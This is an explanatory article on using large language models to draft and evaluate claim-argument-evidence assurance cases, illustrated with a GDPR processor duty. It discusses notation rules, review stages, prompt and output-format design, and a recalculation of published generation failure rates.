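# Generating claim-argument-evidence assurance cases with large language models, and judging their quality

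## Assurance cases and what makes a generated one good

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system or organisation has a stated property or meets a stated requirement. The property is often safety or security, and the case is then called a safety case or a security case. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains one of the main notations for such cases. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes in its definition that the argument must be compelling and must hold for "a defined application in a defined environment". A case for flying a drone over farmland therefore doesn't cover flying the same drone over a city.

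An assurance case usually involves two parties. According to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), the organisation that develops the system writes and reviews the case, and a certification authority then accepts it if it finds no major flaw in the reasoning and no serious weakness in the evidence. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) lists other readers, including operators, auditors and members of the public whom the system may affect. Sometimes no outside authority is involved. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, the maker of an ordinary product does its own assessment. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes a small firm in this position that makes a wildfire-monitoring system.

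Writing a case takes a lot of work. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, and Yu and colleagues estimate that a large case takes several months of manual work. The wildfire firm's main difficulty is deciding what evidence to use. Ikhwantri and colleagues explain that, without compliance staff, it is often unclear which design documents, test reports and internal records count as evidence, or which article of the law each one bears on. The work also continues after approval, because the writers have to revise the case whenever the system or its use changes.

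Large language models could reduce this cost. A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces fluent text in reply to a written instruction, called the prompt. Researchers have used these models to draft assurance cases from the wording of a law, from a reusable template and from a company's own files. Most published experiments used models from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores do not describe the models available now. However, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) warn in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* that a generated argument may look structurally valid and still lack logical coherence or omit links to critical evidence.

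### Claims, arguments and evidence

The form of assurance case at issue here goes by the name claim-argument-evidence, or CAE. The consultancy Adelard developed it, and Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, describe the idea: the author makes claims about a system and presents arguments and evidence to support them. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. An argument explains why certain lower claims, taken together, are enough to establish the claim above them. Evidence is the document, record or test result on which the lowest claims rest. (The word "argument" does double duty in this field. It can mean one such step or the whole structure, and usually only the context tells which.)

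The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, expresses much the same thing as a diagram. A claim becomes a goal, drawn as a rectangle; an argument becomes a strategy, drawn as a parallelogram; and evidence becomes a solution, drawn as a circle. A solution is only a reference to an item of evidence, which matters a good deal when a machine writes the reference. GSN also has elements for context, assumptions and justifications. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) compares the two notations. Their shapes differ and their arrows run in opposite directions, but the larger difference is that CAE authors put more into the written justification of each step, while GSN authors put more into the structure.

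In GSN, a goal may rest on other goals, on strategies or on solutions, but a strategy may rest only on goals, so an author cannot attach a document directly to a strategy. An element can have several parents, but a goal may not support itself, directly or indirectly. A hollow diamond beneath a goal or strategy shows that the author has deliberately left it undeveloped.

### A running example from data-protection law

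The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who handles the data for the controller. For example, a payroll company is a processor for an employer. Article 36 requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority, the public data protection regulator, before starting any processing that would carry a high risk without measures to reduce it. Under Article 28(3)(f), the contract between them must require the processor to help the controller with this duty and several related ones, as far as the nature of the processing and the information available to the processor allow.

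*Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2025) uses a list of GDPR requirements. Requirement R18 is the duty to help the controller with the consultation before any processing starts. A small case for R18 might look like the following invented example.

- **C0**, main claim: the processor helps the controller consult the supervisory authority before risky processing.
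  - **A1**, argument: the processor meets the duty if it has accepted the duty in its contract and is able to carry it out in practice.
    - **C1**, sub-claim: the contract contains the duty.
      - **E1**, evidence: the contract clause.
    - **C2**, sub-claim: a working procedure exists.
      - **E2**, evidence: the procedure document.
      - **E3**, evidence: the record of a past consultation.

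In GSN this would be three goals, one strategy and three solutions, with six links between them.

A tree like this also suits natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. Given the wording of E1 as the premise and C1 as the hypothesis, an NLI model should output "entailment" if the clause supports the claim and "not entailment" if it does not. The output depends only on the wording, so it doesn't show whether the contract exists.

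### Seven properties that can come apart

Suppose a language model has produced the R18 tree. At least seven properties affect its quality, and a small change can spoil one without spoiling others.

A well-formed assurance case follows the rules of its notation, which allow only certain elements and links, forbid circular support, and require support for every claim that the author has not marked as undeveloped. If a link were added so that C2 rested partly on C0, on the grounds that the procedure must work because the processor meets its duty, the main claim would help to support itself, which GSN forbids. The three documents would still be real, and a lawyer who read them might be satisfied. A simple program could find the loop without interpreting the text.

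A case is internally consistent if its statements don't contradict one another. For example, a case is inconsistent if C1 gives the contract's time limit for answering a controller as five working days and C2 gives it as thirty. The tree would still have the same shape and obey every rule, and both figures could have genuine sources, such as the current contract and the previous one.

Structural coherence means that each element has a clear role in supporting the main claim. Swapping E1 and E2 would break this coherence, because the contract clause would then sit under the claim that a procedure exists, and the procedure document under the claim about the contract. The tree would still be well-formed, since GSN allows a link from a goal to a solution, and its statements would not contradict one another. Language models seem prone to this kind of fault, though the evidence here comes from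 only one model. Ikhwantri and Marijan compared cases from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with human-written ones. Most elements of the human-written cases had a counterpart in the generated ones, but the links between them often differed. The comparison is complicated by the fact that GPT-4o had supplied the links in a separate step, after the elements already existed.

Repeatability is how similar the cases are when the same model, or different models, receive the same requirement again. Measuring it requires more than one tree. If asked for R18 a second time, the model may add a sub-claim that the processor trains its staff, with a training register as evidence, and leave out the record of a past consultation. Both trees may still be good. A model that cited the same non-existent record in five runs out of five, however, would be highly repeatable. Ikhwantri and Marijan measure repeatability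 by counting elements and comparing the shapes of trees, and they say explicitly that their metrics are not meant to fully assess logical validity, factual correctness or legal soundness.

They also call it "consistency", a word used in several senses. In logic, a set of statements is consistent when it contains no contradiction, and Rushby uses the word this way when he considers sub-claims that are inconsistent with an added assumption. Ikhwantri and Marijan mean agreement between runs. Ikhwantri and colleagues use "logical consistency" to mean that the evidence and sub-claims support the claim above them. A high consistency score may therefore concern five trees or one, and readers have to check how it was calculated to know which. Using "repeatability" for agreement between runs and "internal consistency" for freedom from contradiction at least separates those two senses.

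Grounding is the link between an evidence element and a real document that someone can retrieve. Suppose E3 cites a consultation record with a plausible date and file number, but no such file exists. The wording would not reveal the problem. The tree would still have the right shape, and an NLI model that compared the description of the record with C2 could correctly answer "entailment". This is an obvious risk with language models, which are good at producing plausible text. One partial remedy is to count how many evidence elements link to a source document, a measure that Ikhwantri and colleagues call citation coverage. They add that it measures traceability, not the correctness of the evidence. A link can lead to a real file that has nothing to do with the claim.

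Evidence is sufficient when it is strong enough to support its claim. Suppose that E2 is a real file but only an unapproved draft, and that E3 is a real record of a consultation that took place two years before the draft. Both items concern the right subject, yet they hardly establish that a working procedure exists. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, propose that sufficiency can be judged only by considering the specific claim the evidence has to address. If C2 were only the claim that the processor has drafted a procedure, the same draft would be ample. A language model or an engineer can therefore easily make weak evidence sufficient by softening the claim. This leaves the parent claim poorly supported, because a draft does little to show that the processor helps anyone.

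Legal adequacy, finally, concerns how closely the main claim matches the law. If C0 left out the word "before", and the clause, the procedure and the record all concerned help that the processor gives within a month after processing has begun, every element would still support the one above it, every document would be real, and the evidence would be strong. The case would still fail, because the duty is to help before processing begins. Actual contracts raise harder questions. In the data that Ikhwantri and Marijan use, one clause labelled "entailment" for R18 offers to fulfil any applicable data-protection law at the controller's request and "reasonable expense". The clause does not mention the supervisory authority or consultation. A lawyer, rather than a measurement of the tree's shape, would have to settle whether such a general promise, made at the controller's expense, discharges the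 duty.

### The four review stages of the GSN standard

Reviewers had a procedure for human-written cases long before language models could draft them. The GSN standard sets out four review stages, which build on a 2007 paper by Tim Kelly of the University of York. SCSC orders the stages by both necessity and difficulty, and advises reviewers to consider stopping if a stage goes badly, since one early fault can produce many apparent faults later.

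In argument comprehension, the reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. This takes a minute for the R18 tree. For a long document in ordinary prose, it can amount to what SCSC calls "industrial archaeology", and reviewers may spend whole rounds on presentation before they reach the substance. In the well-formedness check, which comes next, the reviewer looks for circular arguments, claims with no support, and evidence or whole fragments whose role is unclear. This stage therefore also covers part of structural coherence. Software can do some of the checking.

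To check expressive sufficiency, a reviewer judges whether the author has explained enough for a reader to follow the argument. If A1 were only the words "argument over contract and practice", a reviewer could fairly ask why those two things are enough and what sort of processing counts as risky. The claims might all be true, but nobody could tell yet.

Criticism and defeat is the most demanding stage, and the one that needs real knowledge of the subject. The reviewer asks whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough for the conclusion. SCSC lists six attributes to consider, and most of them have an easy application to R18:

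- Coverage: the processor may serve twenty controllers, while E3 concerns one of them.
- Dependency: E2 and E3 count for less as separate items if the same officer wrote both from the same notes.
- Definition: an author can make a claim safe by narrowing it until it is useless. SCSC's example is a system that is safe on Tuesdays.
- Directness: a procedure document is only indirect evidence of what staff do, whereas the record of an actual consultation is closer to the point.
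- Relevance: the record may date from an earlier version of the procedure.
- Robustness: a processor that once met a deadline by an hour gives less assurance than one that meets it by a week.

At this stage the reviewer also looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

SCSC describes the process as four steps "at least", then adds a fifth, an audit in which the reviewer checks that the items of evidence exist and support the claims as written. Yu and colleagues, who turned the standard's criteria into prompts for language models, adopted the four steps without the audit. The omission is understandable, because a model that receives only the text of a case cannot inspect the evidence itself. But the audit would expose an invented consultation record, and invention is much more likely in a generated case than in one whose author started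 from existing documents. The steps were designed for cases that people write once, and none of them covers repeatability.

### Logic for the argument, belief for the evidence

Rushby divides the work of evaluation differently, by type of step. Reasoning steps lead from claims to a higher claim, and evidential steps lead from evidence to a claim. In the R18 tree, A1 is the only reasoning step. The steps from E1 to C1 and from E2 and E3 to C2 are evidential.

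The reviewer checks a reasoning step with logic, by supposing that C1 and C2 are true and asking whether C0 must then be true. Whether any contract exists doesn't matter at this stage. For an evidential step, the reviewer weighs how far the evidence justifies believing the claim. In one formulation, evidence E supports a hypothesis H when P(H | E) > P(H), that is, when H is more probable given the evidence than it was without it. For C2, the reviewer needs P(C2 | E2 ∧ E3), the probability of a working procedure given both documents. The reviewer cannot get this by adding up what each document contributes alone, because the two may depend on each other. Once the weight of evidence passes some threshold, the claim counts as a "settled fact", and the reviewer can use it as a premise in a reasoning step.

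This is the difference between a valid argument, whose conclusion follows from its premises, and a sound one, whose premises are also true. SCSC makes the same point in its guidance about cases still under construction, whose claims may be waiting for evidence. The argument can be valid, but the case is not yet sound. Similarly, the logic of the R18 tree with the invented record is no worse than before, but C2 has lost half its support.

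How strict should the logic be? Rushby wants every reasoning step to be deductive, so that true sub-claims guarantee the claim above. Many steps in real cases are only inductive, which means that the sub-claims make the claim likely. He writes such a step in the following form, here with the R18 claims filled in:

C1 AND C2 SUGGESTS C0

If the step is any good at all, some missing condition *a* would complete it:

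*a* AND C1 AND C2 IMPLIES C0

For R18, *a* might be that staff follow the procedure whenever a controller asks for help. An author who knows of this condition should add it as a sub-claim and find evidence for it; otherwise, the author cannot tell how large the gap is. Rushby concludes that nobody can estimate the doubt in an inductive reasoning step, and that authors should therefore repair such steps rather than add extra claims meant to raise confidence.

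Rushby addresses an old objection from the philosophy of science. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature, unless something rigid encases part of it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and so on without limit. If the list of conditions never ends, no step about the real world is strictly deductive. Rushby accepts that an unknown condition may always turn up, but answers that labelling the step inductive doesn't help a reviewer, whereas a definite list of conditions commits the author to something the reviewer can challenge. SCSC's standard instead treats assurance arguments as generally inductive and warns reviewers against chasing an "unattainable deductive argument". The two positions are closer than they sound, because Rushby also regards the case as a whole as inductive. He wants to confine the doubt to the evidential steps, where there are ways to weigh it. Rushby's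 standard is probably achievable more often for a compliance case like R18, which has a short list of legal conditions, than for an aircraft. It also gives whoever checks each step a yes-or-no question to answer.

People make both kinds of judgement, and people are prone to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking out what supports a view they already hold. Rushby thinks the developers of a case are especially likely to justify it instead of challenging it, while motivated outsiders make good critics. His example is the case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which exploded in mid-air, killing everyone on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that safety cases were often compliance-only exercises that provided "paper safety". Presenting a case as a tidy diagram does not prevent this. The UK Ministry of Defence warns in its guidance, *Goal Structuring Notation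 and Claim Trees*, that the technique might give an unrealistic impression of rigour if used poorly. Rushby's remedy is to look for defeaters. For a reasoning step, the reviewer imagines a situation in which the claim is false and checks whether the sub-claims rule it out. Such a situation is easy to find in the R18 tree: the clause is in the contract and the procedure works, but the controller's request goes to a mailbox that nobody reads.

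## Generating a case from regulatory text

The simplest way to generate an assurance case is from the law alone. A developer gives a language model one legal requirement and some instructions, and asks for a full tree of claims, arguments and evidence. The model has no company files at this stage, so its evidence elements can only describe the kinds of document that a processor ought to have, and the draft is closer to a plan of what to prove than to a finished case. For R18, E1 would be "a clause in the contract", without reference to any particular contract.

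In their 2025 study, Ikhwantri and Marijan generated assurance cases from regulatory text on a large scale. They wanted cases for training inference models, but few real ones are public, so they had 13 language models write new ones from GDPR requirements. They call the overall method EXCLAIM. Researchers who extract software requirements from regulation face many of the same problems, and their results help explain where a generated case can go wrong.

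### Splitting the law into requirements

A regulation mixes duties with definitions, permissions and instructions to public bodies, so someone must first pick out the duties that can each serve as a main claim. Ikhwantri and Marijan chose duties from a list of 45 GDPR requirements that Orlando Amaral Cejas and colleagues compiled in 2023 for checking data processing agreements, the contracts between controllers and processors. They report using the 20 requirements that an earlier study had used for compliance checking.

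For a law without such a list, the obvious choice is to split the text at its paragraph numbers. Nair and Anish (2026) do this in *From Regulation to Requirements* with Reg2Req, a tool that derives software requirements from a whole regulation. They keep lettered points with their parent paragraph, because a point often states a condition or exception that makes no sense alone. They obtained 398 clauses from the GDPR and 574 from the EU AI Act, and used GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, to classify whether each clause implied anything that a software system must do. On the GDPR, GPT-5 accepted 61 clauses that human annotators had marked as irrelevant and, judging by the published accuracy, missed about six relevant ones. The misses are probably more serious, because someone may notice the odd requirement that an irrelevant clause produces, but a missed clause leaves nothing in the output to notice.

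Still, when Nair and Anish removed the filter and asked for requirements from every clause, the average correctness of the GDPR requirements, as scored by GPT-5.4, fell from 3.81 to 2.81 on a five-point scale.

However, a paragraph of a regulation can cover too much for one assurance case. R18 comes from Article 28(3), which has eight lettered points on subjects from confidentiality to audits. Point (f) alone refers to five other articles, and R18 covers only the last of them. A case for the whole paragraph would have to put about a dozen duties under one main claim.

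*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) divides the regulation more finely. Its tool, TERE4AI, first splits the AI Act with an ordinary script, so the wording cannot change and every piece keeps its location. GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, then extracts single "norms", which may be obligations, prohibitions, permissions, exemptions or rights. Article 10(2), on data governance, yielded ten. A second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, accepts each norm, rejects it or holds it for review. Dividing the text this finely can separate an exception from the duty it limits, and whoever writes the prompt then has to reunite them.

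### Writing the prompt

For each requirement, the EXCLAIM prompt gives an identifier, a name, a description, and a field for "Rationale and Supplemental Guidance". The last line of the prompt names the output format. The prompt has no separate field for the wording of the GDPR article, so unless the rationale quotes it, the model has to rely on the description and on what it learned about the GDPR in training.

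The rationale field suits material that explains a duty without creating one. EU laws begin with numbered recitals, which give the reasons for the articles. Nair and Anish exclude recitals as a source of requirements because they generally impose no binding obligations, but recitals would make good rationale, as would regulators' guidelines.

Abualhaija, Ceci and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-assisted Extraction of Regulatory Requirements*, show how much sources outside a regulation can add to it. Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided, in a machine-readable format. Under European guidelines, this right also covers data collected by observing the person, such as location records or the heartbeat from a fitness tracker. A developer who read only the article might build a system that exports just what the user typed in. Working with legal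 experts, Abualhaija and colleagues wrote 108 requirements for the rights of access and portability, drawing on guidelines, court decisions and academic literature as well as the GDPR.

They then built a tool, XTRAREG, that gave a language model additional legal sources and asked it for requirements. The model still drew mainly on the GDPR. For access, 81.8% of its requirements were correct, but only 68.2% had relevant and complete legal references. For portability, the figures were 85.7% and 50%. Including guidance in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

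Detailed guidance did help in an experiment by Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), reported in *From Regulation to Implementation*. They asked five models to write data protection impact assessments, the risk analyses that Article 35 of the GDPR requires. One prompt quoted the relevant part of Article 35. Another listed 21 required items, including the lawful basis for the processing and how long the controller will keep the data. Most of the models wrote their most complete assessments with the 21-item prompt. Bücheler and colleagues conclude that Article 35 alone may not give a model enough structure.

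The system message in the EXCLAIM prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the request, also assigns the model the role of a legal expert in privacy and security. Ikhwantri and Marijan report only one prompt template, so one cannot tell from their results whether the role made any difference. The same message defines an assurance case, which probably matters more, since a model without a definition might write an essay or a checklist. *Annexe 5* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, contains a suitable definition. It is written for AI systems, so for R18 the developer would have to replace "AI system" with "processor".

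The EXCLAIM prompt doesn't specify whether a "Data Processing Agreement Assurance Case" should cover only the text of the agreement or also what the processor does. Article 28(3) requires the contract to contain the promise of help, so C1 and E1 are enough for a case about the text. A case about the processor's conduct also needs C2, the claim that a working procedure exists. Two runs of the same model could reasonably differ on whether to include C2, and one extra sentence in the prompt specifying the scope would prevent this.

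### Fixing the output format

A program can check a case only if the model writes it in a predictable form. The usual choice is JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields and lists. A schema specifies which fields the output must have and what each may contain. Part of an invented output for R18 might look like this:

```json
{
  "requirement": "R18",
  "main_claim": {
    "id": "C0",
    "text": "The processor helps the controller consult the supervisory authority before risky processing.",
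    "argument": {
      "id": "A1",
      "text": "The contract contains the duty and the processor can carry it out.",
      "sub_claims": [
        {
          "id": "C1",
          "text": "The contract contains the duty.",
          "evidence": [
            {"id": "E1", "text": "Contract clause", "source": null}
          ]
        },
        {
          "id": "C2",
          "text": "A working procedure exists.",
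          "evidence": []
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

This JSON is valid but breaks the rules of the notation, because C2 has no evidence and is not marked as undeveloped. The source under E1 is correctly left empty, since the model was not given a contract.

In this layout, each element sits inside its parent. A claim cannot sit inside itself, so circular support is impossible, but a document that supports two claims has to appear twice. The alternative is a flat list of elements linked by their identifiers. This lets claims share evidence, but it also allows loops, which a program has to check for. Ikhwantri and colleagues' 2026 system for the Cyber Resilience Act uses a tree in which each argument also has a label such as AND or OR, and each evidence element has a type and a confidence score. For R18 the label would be AND, because R18 requires both a promise in a contract and a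 way to keep it.

The developer can request the format in the prompt, as in EXCLAIM, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Constrained decoding is stricter. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and under constrained decoding, software blocks every next token that would break the schema. The output therefore always parses unless it reaches the length limit first. The developer can usually make fields mandatory as well, but a model that has to fill in an evidence field may invent a document when it has no evidence to cite.

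### Repeating, parsing and repairing

Ikhwantri and Marijan called each model five times per requirement, which lets them measure repeatability. A developer could also use repeated calls to choose the best draft or to collect sub-claims that one draft missed. But repeated calls do little to correct an error in the prompt. If the description of R18 leaves out a condition, all five drafts probably will too.

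A program then parses each output, reading it into separate fields. A strict parser will reject a whole case over one missing comma or an introductory sentence before the opening bracket. Nair and Anish's prompt forbids any text outside the JSON object.

A repair program or another language model can fix malformed files. Ikhwantri and colleagues use the json_repair library, which mainly corrects punctuation and should leave the wording of the claims alone. It can also close the brackets of a file that broke off early, producing a valid file that contains only part of the case. In the 2025 study, Ikhwantri and Marijan sent malformed files to GPT-4o instead. A language model can repair worse damage, but it can also rewrite the case. If the repaired file contains evidence and the first draft had none, GPT-4o added that evidence.

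*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a program that uses fixed rules to reject unacceptable drafts, even if they parse. Every claim must have evidence or be labeled as an assumption that needs human approval. Every sub-claim the policy requires must be present, no two claims may directly conflict, and every model-written element must have a record of the model and prompt that produced it. If a draft breaks a rule, the program lists the violations and the model tries again. Moghaddam illustrates the design with examples but reports no failure rates.

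For the fragment above, the program would report that C2 has no evidence. The model could fix this by naming a plausible procedure document, but the second draft would then pass the completeness check and be worse than the first. Moghaddam guards against this by accepting evidence only from authorised sources that the system has retrieved. A developer working from the law alone has no such sources, so the better repair is to mark C2 as undeveloped.

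A language model can also act as the gate. In TERE4AI, Claude Opus 5.5 checks the requirements for each article of the AI Act and marks doubtful batches for human review. Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of requirements from 14 batches, 3 of which the model had rejected. Most of the experts gave high ratings to all nine sampled requirements from the rejected batches. It is hard to tell whether the gate was too strict or the experts were too lenient, because they gave almost every requirement in the study a 4 or 5 out of 5.

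### The EXCLAIM failure counts

Ikhwantri and Marijan report calling 13 models five times for each of 20 requirements, which produced 1,300 files. About 25% were valid JSON at the first attempt, and GPT-4o repaired the malformed files with a reported 100% success rate. They kept 1,000 cases, 727 from open-weight models and 273 from three OpenAI models. They describe failed outputs that merely copied the assurance-case template, contained only a main claim, or lacked sub-claims or evidence.

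These figures do not agree with the paper's tables. One table lists 587 error files out of 950. The errors of the ten open models add up to 587, and ten models would produce 950 files from 19 requirements with five calls each. Ikhwantri and Marijan mention 19 requirements when they describe their later experiments. But the percentages for each model assume 100 files rather than 95, so Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 95 errors, has a printed success rate of 5% although it probably produced no valid files.

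The rows for the OpenAI models contain a different mistake. Each "success" rate repeats the error count as a percentage (GPT-4o has two errors and a rate of 2%), so these are almost certainly error rates. With 19 requirements, the three models would have produced 285 files, and subtracting their 12 errors leaves 273, the number that Ikhwantri and Marijan kept. The table below recalculates the rates assuming 95 files per model.

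| Model | Files with errors | Printed success rate | Recalculated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (4k) | 4 | 4% | 96% |
| Phi-4 | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o (8k) | 6 | 6% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84 | 16% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 15% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 9% | 4% |
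| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 8% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95 | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 95 | 5% | 0% |

On this reading, 636 of 1,235 files (51%) were valid at the first attempt, about twice the figure in the text. If the OpenAI models had succeeded as rarely as the table indicates, the overall rate would be about 30%, so the mistake in the table may also have affected the text.

The repair step also looks less successful. The open models first produced 363 valid files, and Ikhwantri and Marijan kept 727, so at least 364 of the open-model cases they kept had passed through GPT-4o. Another 223 open-model files are missing from the final set. It may be that GPT-4o always returned valid JSON, as they report, and that they discarded repaired files that still had no sub-claims or evidence. The July 2025 revision contains all of these inconsistencies. Settling the matter would require the raw outputs, since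 the public code, according to Ikhwantri and colleagues, covers the training of the inference models and an evaluation interface.

The repairs also blur the differences between models. If Gemma 2 27B produced no valid files, GPT-4o partly wrote every surviving case attributed to it. Any comparison of models by element counts or graph distance has to account for this.

### Format failures in later experiments

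In the 2025 study, the larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made more format errors than the smaller ones. Qwen2.5 7B made none, while the Qwen2.5 model with ten times as many parameters made 84. The larger models may have regularly produced output that the parser could not handle, such as JSON with an explanation around it.

Bücheler and colleagues' experiments support the idea that the prompt and the task matter as much as the model. Besides the impact assessments, they asked their five models for battery passports, which are digital records of a battery's materials and other properties under EU law. They used four prompts that requested JSON and ran each one 20 times per model. Llama 3.1 8B returned valid JSON in 97.5% of its runs and GPT-4o in 76.2%, although in EXCLAIM Llama had failed almost every time and GPT-4o hardly ever.

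Valid JSON was also the easiest test in Bücheler and colleagues' study. Of the 400 battery passports, 82.2% were valid JSON and 63.2% matched the schema of the industrial data standard they used. Only 13 passed the full validator, which also checks requirements such as unique identifiers and permitted properties. Nine of those 13 came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model newer than any in EXCLAIM, but they made up only 11.2% of its runs. Adding instructions lowered schema validity from 98%, when the prompt contained the text of the regulation, to 5%, when it contained annotated text, a full template and extraction rules. Length may be part of the cause, since the full template encourages longer answers and outputs were cut off at 32,000 tokens.

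A detailed prompt improved the legal content of the impact assessments, but a comparable prompt ruined the format of the battery passports. To guard against this, a developer could ask for the content in one call and convert it to the schema in another, although the second call may change the content.

Developers can now use constrained decoding to remove one of the EXCLAIM failures, malformed syntax. A strict schema can also exclude a case that has only a main claim or no evidence field, but it cannot stop a model from copying the template's placeholder text into the right fields. Little direct evidence shows how often the strongest models of 2026 still do this. Ikhwantri and colleagues generated 70 cases with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model from Alibaba, and obtained 356 evidence elements, about five per case. Cases without evidence were probably uncommon, but a repair library had corrected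 the outputs, so the result does not show how often the model's first attempts failed.

### What goes missing between the law and the claim

A perfectly formatted case can still misstate the law, and some of the errors are already in the text given to the model. In the EXCLAIM description of R18, the processor helps the controller in "consulting the supervisory authorities prior to processing to mitigate the risk". The description omits the condition in Article 36 that an impact assessment has shown a high risk in the absence of measures to reduce it. It also omits the limit in Article 28(3)(f) on how much help the processor owes.

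The last four words of the description, "to mitigate the risk", have also changed meaning. In Article 36, they describe the measures that the controller takes, but in the description they read like the purpose of the consultation. A model that follows this wording might add a sub-claim that the consultation reduced the risk and ask for evidence of the reduction, which the law does not require of a processor. Without the condition, a processor whose customers do no high-risk processing would also seem to fail R18, because it has no consultation record to show.

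Models have trouble with conditions and exceptions even when they have the original text. Six requirements engineers rated the requirements that GPT-5 derived in Reg2Req. Correctness averaged 3.74 out of 5 for the GDPR and 3.54 for the AI Act, lower than completeness or clarity. The low scores came mainly from clauses with exceptions or conditions, and from clauses that grant a right without stating what a system must do about it. The engineers had no legal training, so they may have missed subtler errors.

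The same weakness appears in milder form with GPT-6 Astra. In the TERE4AI study, most experts rated all 37 sampled requirements as correct and complete. At least one expert marked six of them as not specific to the system, and all six rested on a norm that is optional or applies only in some circumstances. For example, the AI Act lets a provider choose to test a system in real-world conditions. One expert objected that the priority "must" turned an option into "an obligation not stated". TERE4AI decides which articles apply to a system, but it does not check whether each norm within an article applies. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues note that XTRAREG's requirements also sometimes overlook exceptions. The three studies used different laws and measures, so they do not show how fast models are improving.

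A model can also lose content simply by copying a cross-reference instead of the text it refers to. Article 28(3)(d) obliges a processor to respect the conditions "referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4". Those paragraphs require the controller's authorisation before the processor hires another processor, and require the second processor to accept the same obligations. From this, GPT-5 derived the requirement that the system shall respect the conditions in paragraphs 2 and 4. A rater gave it the lowest score because nobody could build or test anything from it. An assurance case with that requirement as its main claim would have the same defect, even if the argument supporting it were well structured.

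In Reg2Req, GPT-5 identified 84% of the references in the GDPR and 87% of those in the AI Act, and almost everything it identified was a real reference. It missed some informal ones, such as "paragraphs 1 and 2" in Article 14(3). The model also needs the text that each reference points to. The prompt for R18 should include Article 36, and probably the part of Article 35 that explains when an impact assessment is necessary.

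The duty can also be assigned to the wrong party. For R18, a main claim that the processor itself consults the authority would sound plausible but be wrong, because the processor's duty is to help the controller do so. Reg2Req's format makes this mistake easy, because every requirement begins with "The system shall". Article 1(3) of the GDPR provides that nobody may restrict the movement of personal data within the EU on data-protection grounds. GPT-5 turned this into a requirement that the system shall not restrict such movement, although the human annotators had judged that the clause states a principle for legislation and sets no requirement for software.

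One remedy is to record the parts of a duty separately before a model drafts any claims. Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues (2025) extract obligations from the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues say that in this kind of extraction, each entry includes whom the rule addresses, whether it is an obligation or a permission, and what must be true for it to apply. They add that an evaluation of a similar system found systematic disagreement about who benefits from an obligation, so a person should probably confirm the entries.

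For R18, the separate parts would give a longer main claim: "If an impact assessment shows that processing would be high-risk without measures to reduce the risk, the processor helps the controller consult the supervisory authority before processing begins, as far as the nature of the processing and the information available to the processor allow." A lawyer can compare that sentence with Articles 28 and 36 in a few minutes, before the model writes the rest of the tree.

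## Generating a case from an argument pattern

An argument pattern is a reusable assurance-case template with placeholders for system-specific details. The R18 tree could be the basis for one, because many of a processor's duties need both a contract clause and a way of carrying it out. A developer who has to write cases for 20 GDPR requirements could draw that structure once and reuse it.

A language model that drafts from the law alone has to choose the sub-claims, decide how they combine and keep to the notation. When it works from a pattern, a person has already made most of these choices. The model still has to fill the placeholders, decide how many times to repeat a branch, and sometimes pick from a short list of options. Earlier software could also fill patterns, but most of those tools extract the details from formal design models, which many systems lack, as Odu, Belle and colleagues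 explain in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024). A language model can take these details from ordinary documents.

### Turning a pattern into text rules

GSN patterns are diagrams. To put them in a prompt, Odu and colleagues rewrite each one as a list of predicates, which are short formal statements about the pattern's elements and links.

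| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Goal(ID, text) | A goal with this identifier and wording exists. Strategies, solutions, contexts, assumptions and justifications have similar predicates. |
| SupportedBy(X, [Y], D) | Y supports X at depth D of the tree. |
| InContextOf(X, [Y], D) | The context, assumption or justification Y applies to X. |
| HasPlaceholder(X) | X contains text in curly brackets that the author must replace. |
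| Uninstantiated(X) | X still has generic content. |
| Undeveloped(X) | The argument below X is unfinished. |
| HasChoice(X, [Y], label) | The author chooses which of the listed elements support X. |
| HasMultiplicity(X, [Y], label) | The label gives how many instances of Y support how many instances of X. |
| IsOptional(X, [Y], label) | Y may support X but does not have to. |

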